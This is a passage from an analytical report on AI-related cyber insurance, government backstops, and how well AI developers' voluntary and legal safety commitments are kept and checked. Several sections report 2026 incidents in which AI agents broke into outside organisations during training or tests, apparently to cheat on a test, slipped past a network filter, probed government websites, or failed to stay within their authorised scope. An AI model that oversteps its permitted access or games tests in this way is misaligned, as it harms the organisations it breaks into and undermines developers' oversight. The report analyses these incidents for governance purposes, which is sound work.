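QuiltWorks could increase this kind of risk, because it encourages more of an insurer's customers to depend on Falcon. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 customers in the example already use a vendor's software, and a coalition led by that vendor persuades another 2,000 to adopt it. If the software cuts the new users' independent claims by a fifth, it prevents six claims and saves the insurer $6 million a year. But a failure of the software would hit 2,000 more customers. If each of them claimed $1 million, the insurer would save money on average only if the chance of such a failure was below 0.3% a year. If each claimed $100,000, the chance would have to be below 3%.

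A short outage is more like the second case, so QuiltWorks may well reduce average losses but increase losses in the worst year. Its insurers could limit that risk by capping the share of their customers that rely on Falcon, but CrowdStrike would have little reason to encourage a cap.

### Which policies exclude AI

Many insurers have filed exclusions for AI, but most of the publicity concerns general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. Cyber insurance instead pays for the consequences of break-ins and ransomware.

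The exclusion forms from Verisk's ISO unit differ in scope. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI from cover for both physical harm and "advertising injury", which includes defamation, while CG 40 48 leaves cover for physical harm in place, according to AI Central. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

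If criminals used an AI model to break into the hospital group and encrypt its records, the group would claim on its cyber policy, and neither ISO form would affect that claim. In its report, CyberCube expects cover for AI-assisted attacks to generally stay in cyber and crime policies. The ISO exclusions could matter if an AI system run by the hospital group injured a visitor. So the spread of these exclusions is not evidence that insurers have stopped covering AI-enabled cyber attacks.

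The best evidence on what insurers have filed is RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), which reviews AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover some of them, and those whose policies don't mention AI. The last group is the largest, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. One insurer can be in different groups for different types of policy.

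RAND identified the silent insurers by elimination, so their number is less certain than the existence of the exclusions. It also has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms. RAND mainly concludes that silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes like Merck's more likely.

Where insurers take a position, they tend to cover specific problems. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and types of exclusion. Only 461 of the 1,430 combinations had a public position that could be classified. Of those, about 53% offered cover, 27% were silent and 20% excluded the threat. The paper relied mostly on marketing material and public filings rather than signed contracts, and it treats the 53% as an upper limit.

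Insurance is least suited to covering the failure of an AI model that thousands of companies rely on. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses. An individual company might still have a valid claim under its own policy, but insurers have no special arrangement for paying everyone at once. The risk fails three of the study's six tests of insurability: the losses aren't independent, they have no clear maximum, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover them.

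### How AI could cause many claims together

RAND lists five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate. One is a universal attack, in which the same method works against many AI systems. Others are dependence on a common model or cloud provider and AI's ability to make existing attacks more effective. Hinton highlights a fourth that better patching wouldn't prevent, "legal shock", in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common AI practice grounds for claims against many companies.

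CyberCube sorts AI losses into six families of events:

- legal claims over how a model was built or uses protected information
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- physical harm
- attacks that use AI to exploit people or machines
- failures in the chain of AI suppliers

The last two are the most familiar to cyber insurers. But CyberCube puts the Hugging Face breach in the third family, because OpenAI's agents acted on their own. Cyber coverage often depends on whether somebody acted maliciously, and an agent that breaks into another company to cheat on a test is hard to classify as malicious or not. The company it attacked has suffered a break-in whatever the agent's reasons, so the insurers could argue over whose policy should pay.

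These lists help insurers think of events that their models might leave out, but they include no estimates of how likely those events are. Insurers can also learn very little from past cases about an attack on 5,000 customers at once. In the databases RAND examined, 84% of public generative-AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of generative-AI lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

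### How large the loss could be

Insurers worldwide collect roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter used several commercial models to estimate the insured loss from cyber catastrophes in a year bad enough to be expected about once in 200 years. The estimates, which assumed $14 billion in annual premiums, ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. Estimates that differ by a factor of two are a weak basis for setting capital, and the models behind them predate frontier AI systems that can take over simulated networks.

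Still, the insurance industry as a whole could absorb a $33 billion loss. Hurricane Ian cost insurers more than $50 billion in 2022, and the industry survived because it had capital from many other kinds of business. Specialist cyber insurers have less of that capital. Private insurers could probably cover the losses from a severe cyber event if they spread them widely enough, but customers would have to pay for the capital needed.

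An extreme event could cost far more. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a hypothetical major attack on financial payment systems would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That was the average across several versions of the scenario, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Most of this would be lost output that no policy covers, so it shouldn't be compared directly with insured losses. Households, companies and governments would bear that lost output even if every insurer paid in full.

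A newer estimate from AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe of any kind, not only a cyber attack, at about $100 billion. Economic harm would run to trillions more if insurers withdrew and businesses slowed their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC also believes that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote AIUC's report, but AIUC sells the product that would fill the gap, and some people in the industry think its warnings are exaggerated.

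Cover designed for AI is tiny by comparison. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In the earlier example of Trout's insurance mandate, a developer would need $2 billion of cover, equal to 40 policies of Munich Re's size. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that existing AI policies often cover risks that older policies may already have included, so some of them may add little protection.

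Nick Studer, chief executive of Marsh's insurance brokerage arm, told the newspaper that insurers had too little capacity for AI risk but that this was changing. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen thinks insurers can cover AI-enabled cyber incidents under carefully designed policies, but that failures hitting many organisations at once are much harder to insure. He recommends narrow cover and conservative limits, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. An insurer that follows this advice is more likely to survive a catastrophe but will pay for a smaller share of the losses.

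Investors could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds, which pay them a high return unless a specified disaster happens, in which case the insurer keeps their money. Insurers have sold bonds for cyber catastrophes since 2023. Leung and colleagues think bonds for AI failures will be harder to arrange because nobody has agreed on what should trigger them. The length of an outage at an AI provider is easy to measure, but a ten-hour outage might cost one customer nothing and force another to close for the day.

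Customers can also reduce the loss itself by arranging a second AI provider or keeping a manual backup process. Either option costs money every year, but it works even if the insurer refuses to pay.

### How a government backstop would work

A backstop is a government promise to pay insured losses above a set level. The US created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers began to exclude terrorist attacks from their policies. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that this backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, lets the government and private insurers share extreme losses and gives insurers information about what attacks might cost.

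Suppose the same terms applied to cyber attacks. The insurer in the example collects $250 million a year in premiums, and the shared flaw leads to $5 billion in claims.

The scheme applies only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. The insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, which is $50 million. Of the remaining $4.95 billion, the government pays 80%, or $3.96 billion, and the insurer pays $990 million. The scheme is capped at $100 billion a year, and neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses above that.

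Afterwards, the government can recover money through a surcharge on insurance policies, called recoupment. If insurers together have paid less than a threshold of tens of billions of dollars, the Treasury must collect 140% of what the government paid. If this were the year's only event, policyholders, including those whose insurers had no customers with the flaw, would have to pay about $5.5 billion.

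With the backstop, the insurer would still owe $1.04 billion, about four years of premiums, so it would still need roughly $1 billion in capital, down from nearly $5 billion. If investors earned the same 8% return and the government charged no upfront fee, the premium would fall from almost $60,000 to about $24,000. Many more firms could then afford to insure, which is a strong argument for a backstop.

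### Moral hazard and the case for acting first

A backstop also gives insurers less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the insurer could persuade 1,000 customers to move away from the shared software. Without the backstop, this would save it $1 billion if the flaw appeared, or $10 million a year on average. With the backstop, 80% of that saving would go to the government, leaving the insurer $2 million a year. If the effort cost $5,000 a year per customer, or $5 million in total, the insurer would do it without the backstop but not with it.

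The government could correct some of this by charging an upfront fee that rises when too many of an insurer's customers rely on one supplier. It could also require insured firms to report incidents and repair critical flaws promptly. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as higher for a government backstop than for any of the other five arrangements they compare, including mutual pools and catastrophe bonds. They want insurers to keep a meaningful share of the loss. Even with these measures, a backstop would not compensate people harmed by a breach who have no legal claim, because it covers only insured losses.

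The best reply to the moral-hazard objection is that a government may pay even without a planned scheme. In September 2025 the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyber attack stopped the carmaker's production for weeks. The government had collected no fee in advance and set no security conditions for such help. Other companies could reasonably expect similar support if they were large enough. A planned scheme at least lets the government decide beforehand who qualifies and what they must do in return.

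### Where backstop proposals stand

The US has no dedicated backstop for cyber catastrophes. The terrorism programme can cover losses under cyber policies, but only if the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism. An attack by criminals seeking a ransom would be unlikely to qualify, and a faulty update from CrowdStrike certainly wouldn't. In 2022 the Treasury asked for views on a federal response to catastrophic cyber losses, and in its 2023 cyber strategy the White House promised to look into one, but neither led to a scheme.

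Some industry officials now want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. One possible model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear liability. Under that law, operators buy private insurance for the first layer of damage, and after a serious accident every operator contributes to a shared second layer. A shared layer for AI would give developers the same reason to watch one another as Trout's mutual insurer would. It would suit a few large developers better than thousands of companies that all run the same software.

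In the UK, the government-backed reinsurer Pool Re covers physical damage from terrorist cyber attacks, but not ordinary ransomware. The EU has no common scheme for cyber losses. Neither appears close to adopting a broader backstop. Leung and colleagues expect a government programme for AI losses to come last, if it comes at all, because no disaster has yet forced politicians to act. They expect insurers to add more sub-limits and exclusions first, which would leave customers with more of the risk.

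### The G7's plan to rehearse

Governments have done more to rehearse for a crisis than to plan how to pay for one. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and agreed to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined AI-driven cyber attack. National authorities will write the scenarios and use the results to revise their emergency manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Banks and other private institutions may take part in some of the exercises.

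LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) reports that possible scenarios include an attack made more powerful by AI and an attack on AI infrastructure itself. It also reports that in 2026 attackers exploited more than 70% of vulnerabilities on or before the day they became public, compared with about 20% in 2018. If the 2026 figure is right, many organisations will have no chance to patch before an attack starts, and recovery will matter more.

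The G7's Cyber Expert Group completed a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026, building on one from 2024, and has adopted a plan to hold them more often (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Future exercises could also test how quickly a government could decide whether an attack qualified for public money under a backstop while investigators still disagreed about who was behind it.

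## Whether voluntary commitments are kept, and who can check them

Firms make many of the promises in a voluntary framework to the public at large, and nobody in particular can sue if they break one. Merck, by contrast, could sue its insurers when they refused to pay, because an insurance policy is a contract. When a firm breaks a promise that nobody can enforce in court, the consequences depend on who can detect the breach and who can penalize the firm for it.

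### Five questions about accountability

Five questions show whether a framework makes its members answer to anyone:

1. Is the rule public?
2. Does someone independent check compliance?
3. Who learns the result?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Can outsiders who bear the harm complain or take part?

Legal requirements don't guarantee compliance either. CISA publishes its patching rules for federal agencies and scans their systems, but its earlier directive on known exploited flaws had no penalty for missing a deadline.

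For QuiltWorks, CrowdStrike's public documents leave most of the answers blank.

| Question | Answer from the public documents |
|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Not disclosed. CrowdStrike describes the steps of the service but no required level of security |
| Does someone independent check compliance? | Not disclosed |
| Who learns the result? | The customer's board gets a report, and insurers get some view of the customer's exposure. Anyone else: not disclosed |
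| What follows a breach? | Not disclosed |
| Can outsiders complain or take part? | Not disclosed |

The private contracts may contain better answers. CrowdStrike's launch release also mentions more than 10,000 certified professionals in its partner network, but their certificates show that they were trained, not that anyone inspects the repairs.

Insurers come closest to having a sanction. According to CrowdStrike's May release, they are "raising the bar" for cover, so a hospital group that ignored serious flaws might lose its policy. That would punish the customer, but the releases mention no consequence for CrowdStrike if its scan misses a flaw, or for OpenAI if its agents escape from a test. A patient whose records leaked would also have nobody in the coalition to complain to.

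### What existing law can enforce

QuiltWorks members still have to obey the law, and four areas of law matter most here.

Contract law protects the customer. If CrowdStrike agreed to scan a hospital group's patient portal and never did, the group could sue, though a cap on liability might leave it with little compensation. Patients normally can't sue over a contract they didn't sign.

US state insurance supervisors check that insurers can pay their claims, and they take complaints from policyholders. If Liberty Mutual wrongly rejected the group's claim, the group could complain to its state's supervisor as well as sue. But the supervisor has no authority over how CrowdStrike scans or how OpenAI contains its agents.

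CrowdStrike is a listed company, so securities law prohibits it from misleading investors. If it claimed that QuiltWorks had halved customers' losses while its own data showed no change, investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could sue. The SEC made a similar claim against the software company SolarWinds over a statement about security on its website. A judge allowed that part of the case to continue in 2024, but the SEC dropped it in 2025. Vague claims, such as that CrowdStrike "defines the standard", are much harder to challenge, so a company that promises nothing specific gives investors and the SEC little to sue over.

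Competition law mostly limits what a coalition can do to enforce its rules. If all insurers refused to cover any firm that failed to patch, that would be a strong private sanction. US law exempts much of the insurance business from federal competition law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. Each insurer can decide on its own to refuse a careless customer, but agreeing with other insurers to do so would be legally risky. Competition law could also make AI developers wary of agreeing to delay their models.

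### How developers scored on earlier promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers independently searched the company's own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

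The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and none got full marks. This is the most worrying result for cyber risk because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible. With three indicators and no full marks, the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

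A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it publicly would also score zero. The study therefore measures how much outsiders can confirm, and the true rate of compliance could be higher. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

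These scores measure companies' promises rather than their conduct. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle to holding developers to their commitments. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which is wording a company can hardly violate.

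### Promises that change after publication

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked the changes against each developer's own account of the revision. Where developers published such accounts, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient test that gives credit for naming the general area of a change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

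About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as changes, the share falls to just under half. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the stricter test, their accounts missed 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

Anthropic's language models did most of the first coding and all the repeat checks, and Anthropic's policy was among those they coded. No second person coded the documents independently, but Zhu published the coding so that others can check it. Most disagreements in the repeat checks were over whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that developers weaken more commitments than they strengthen.

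### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic made the most important rewrite on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, which most readers had taken as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

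Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. Suppose a three-month pause costs a developer $1 billion if its rivals also pause, but $5 billion if they continue and take its customers. The developer might accept a $1 billion cost but not a $5 billion one. A law that made everyone pause would save each developer $4 billion compared with pausing alone.

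Anthropic's new policy retains two promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its precautions fall short of those of its relevant competitors and those competitors can all make a strong case that their models are safe. The second promise depends on Anthropic having strong evidence about its competitors' safety, so developers need outside verification of one another's safety almost as much as the public does.

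Neither promise would do much about cyber attacks. A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and a model could break into thousands of hospitals well before it reached that level. Williams and Freund also point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed the policy's references to cyber operations, though earlier versions had only listed them as a capability under assessment, without a formal threshold.

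Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first critical of the change but became more positive. A footnote in the old pledge already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company wouldn't follow. They also like the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, with its reasons for continuing. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments.

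I think Williams and Freund are right about honesty, but their defence weakens the case for replacing regulation with voluntary promises, because it implies that the pledge was weakest when it would have mattered most. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it concludes in the policy that third parties should probably govern all the relevant frontier developers.

A smaller episode shows the same weakness. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the delay, and rushing the tests may well have made them worse, but it was able to extend its own deadline after missing it.

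Anthropic has since added some outside checks. Each year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were safe. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An auditor would therefore first have to establish which promises applied on which date.

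### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for self-restraint comes from steps developers took in 2026 that no law required. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to trusted partners in June, two months after announcing the model.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October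 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions were probably expensive, though the companies haven't published the cost. Idle training time and a cancelled launch are serious losses for companies competing with well-funded rivals. The decisions suggest that developers don't care only about getting ahead. They also show how poorly a written pledge predicts behaviour, because Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to do so. Its policy still commits it to delay in two situations, but otherwise leaves it free to pause without requiring it to.

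But most of this restraint came after something had gone wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. By the end of September, the companies faced investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and a US senator, so fear of the law may partly explain their restraint. If the first serious incident hits thousands of firms at once, pausing afterwards will not protect them.

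The shelved release is the strongest case, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. But OpenAI also designed the tests, judged the results and decided what to do.

Outsiders also couldn't check the pauses properly. Press reports gave different reasons for the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

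### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It is one page long, voluntary and legally unenforceable. Each company agreed to four layers of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*:

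- internal controls on what models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The Accord is more relevant to the Hugging Face attack than anything in QuiltWorks, because it explicitly covers models that break into systems during training. But Kumari's *US AI accord* says that each company can choose its own auditor and that the Accord doesn't specify a testing method. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors' findings go to the company's own board. The quoted text doesn't mention publication, a penalty or a way for victims to complain.

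Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the independent assessments a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still fair, because a company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

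Outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But the auditor may start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards. These would make audits easier to compare if the companies published the audits.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines. The Accord states that its steps may later become law.

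### Three older private regimes

Other industries have tried to police themselves for decades, with very different sanctions.

| Regime | Who checks | Who sees the result | Strongest private sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | An approved assessor for large merchants, usually the merchant itself for small ones | The merchant's bank and the card networks | Fines and loss of the right to accept cards |
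| INPO (US nuclear power) | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | The operator, other operators' chief executives and the industry's insurer | Pressure from other operators, dearer insurance or loss of membership |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | At first, only the companies themselves | At first, mainly the trade association | Expulsion from the association, in theory |

Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks created PCI DSS, a detailed public standard for protecting card data, in 2004. They enforce it through contracts with the banks that process merchants' payments. Few shops can do without card payments, so the threat of losing them is serious. But passing an assessment has not always meant being secure. Target passed one in September 2013, weeks before attackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it.

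Compliance also tends to lapse between assessments. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, found that the share of organisations fully compliant at interim checks rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, then fell to 28% in 2019. The standard has clearly changed what merchants spend money on, but there is no reliable estimate of how many thefts it has prevented.

US law gave the card networks much of their reason to write a security standard. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the losses from fraud. Courts also enforce the contracts that require merchants to follow the standard, and Nevada law requires merchants that accept cards to follow it.

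INPO, the institute that the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, has a stronger record. It inspects each plant about every two years and gives it a grade, which affects the plant's insurance costs. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and they have reason to care about the worst ones, because another accident could shut down everybody's plants. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

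INPO can't take all the credit, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period. Joseph Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and senior executives left.

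INPO does badly on the third and fifth questions because it keeps its inspection reports confidential. A campaign group sued to get copies that INPO had given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Publishing everything isn't always best, since confidentiality may make operators more honest with inspectors. But confidentiality is easier to accept when a public regulator can read the reports and close the plant.

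The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to sign up to the programme's principles, but for more than a decade it didn't require outside audits. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' plants reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members' plants. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

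The same two economists also found that the programme reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Both findings make sense if companies respond to harm to themselves. An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By that logic, QuiltWorks should do better at preventing ransomware that shuts down the hospital group than at preventing theft of its patients' records.

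Mandatory reporting exposed the weakness of Responsible Care. Since the late 1980s, US law has required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belong to the programme. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because of those reports. The association later required members to get outside certification.

### When a commitment is likely to hold

These cases suggest that a firm will keep an expensive promise when someone outside the firm can detect a broken promise and make breaking it cost more than keeping it, and the firm can't avoid the penalty by leaving the scheme. The payroll company in the earlier example lost $50,000 a year by keeping its pledge to buy a security control. If leaving the scheme meant that banks would stop processing its payments, it would keep the pledge even if no regulator visited. But the banks would need a reason to be that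 strict, and in the card industry the law helped provide one.

Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the card networks. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a developer that failed an audit, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers they would have to punish. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines. Insurers could take on that role for hospitals and payroll companies, but only for those that want a policy.

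### What a framework could publish

A framework could let outsiders test it without revealing any unpatched flaws. QuiltWorks, for example, could publish:

- its minimum requirements, with a marked-up copy whenever they change
- the number of customers enrolled, and how many left or failed to meet the requirements
- the number of serious flaws found and confirmed, with the share repaired within three, 30 and 90 days
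- the number of customers that suffered a serious breach, including those that had recently left
- the name of any outside auditor, who pays it, and a summary of its findings
- every sanction imposed on a member or customer, without naming the customer

The number of serious flaws found matters as much as the number repaired. Repairing 900 would be an excellent result if the scheme had found 1,000, but a poor one if it had found 100,000. CrowdStrike should also choose the measures before it sees the results, so that it can't publish only the ones that look best.

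AI developers could do something similar for pauses by publishing the start and end dates, the systems affected and the conditions for restarting. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could confirm that training had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In November the research non-profit METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026), and confirming a pause would be simpler than making that assessment.

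QuiltWorks alone still couldn't show that its customers suffer fewer attacks than similar firms outside the scheme, because it can't make those firms report their breaches. Researchers could test Responsible Care because the law required the same pollution data from members and non-members. To do the same for cyber attacks, they would need a law that made QuiltWorks customers and outside firms report incidents in the same way.

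## What binding rules require and whether they reduce harm

Laws, especially in the EU, already require some of the incident reports that a fair test of QuiltWorks would need. But each law covers only certain firms, some penalties haven't taken effect, and there is little evidence that such rules reduce losses.

### What AI developers must do

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties also cover open-weight models.

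A code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, developers must assess whether their models could help with cyber attacks, among other risks. When an incident is connected with their model, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, which included questions to leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,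 said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report can't cover what companies don't know, and she added that they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be just under €400 million based on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The Commission could also ban a model from the European market, though it wasn't considering this at the time of that report. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the US influences enforcement.

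It is also unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, because some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court disagreed, the EU would have little power over the 2026 incidents that had no outside attacker. Google disclosed another such incident in September, when it said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

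Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have written rules for frontier developers in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its promises. A developer can weaken a promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That should make the silent revisions Zhu found harder to get away with, though it doesn't stop a developer from promising very little.

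SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A ransomware attack that cost the hospital group $5 million would probably not count, even if a frontier model had planned it. The Hugging Face breach might qualify only under a category for models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

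New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department already enforces a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers, so the office can draw on that experience.

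### What software makers must do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers almost any software or connected device that a company sells in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They have to report even for products they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

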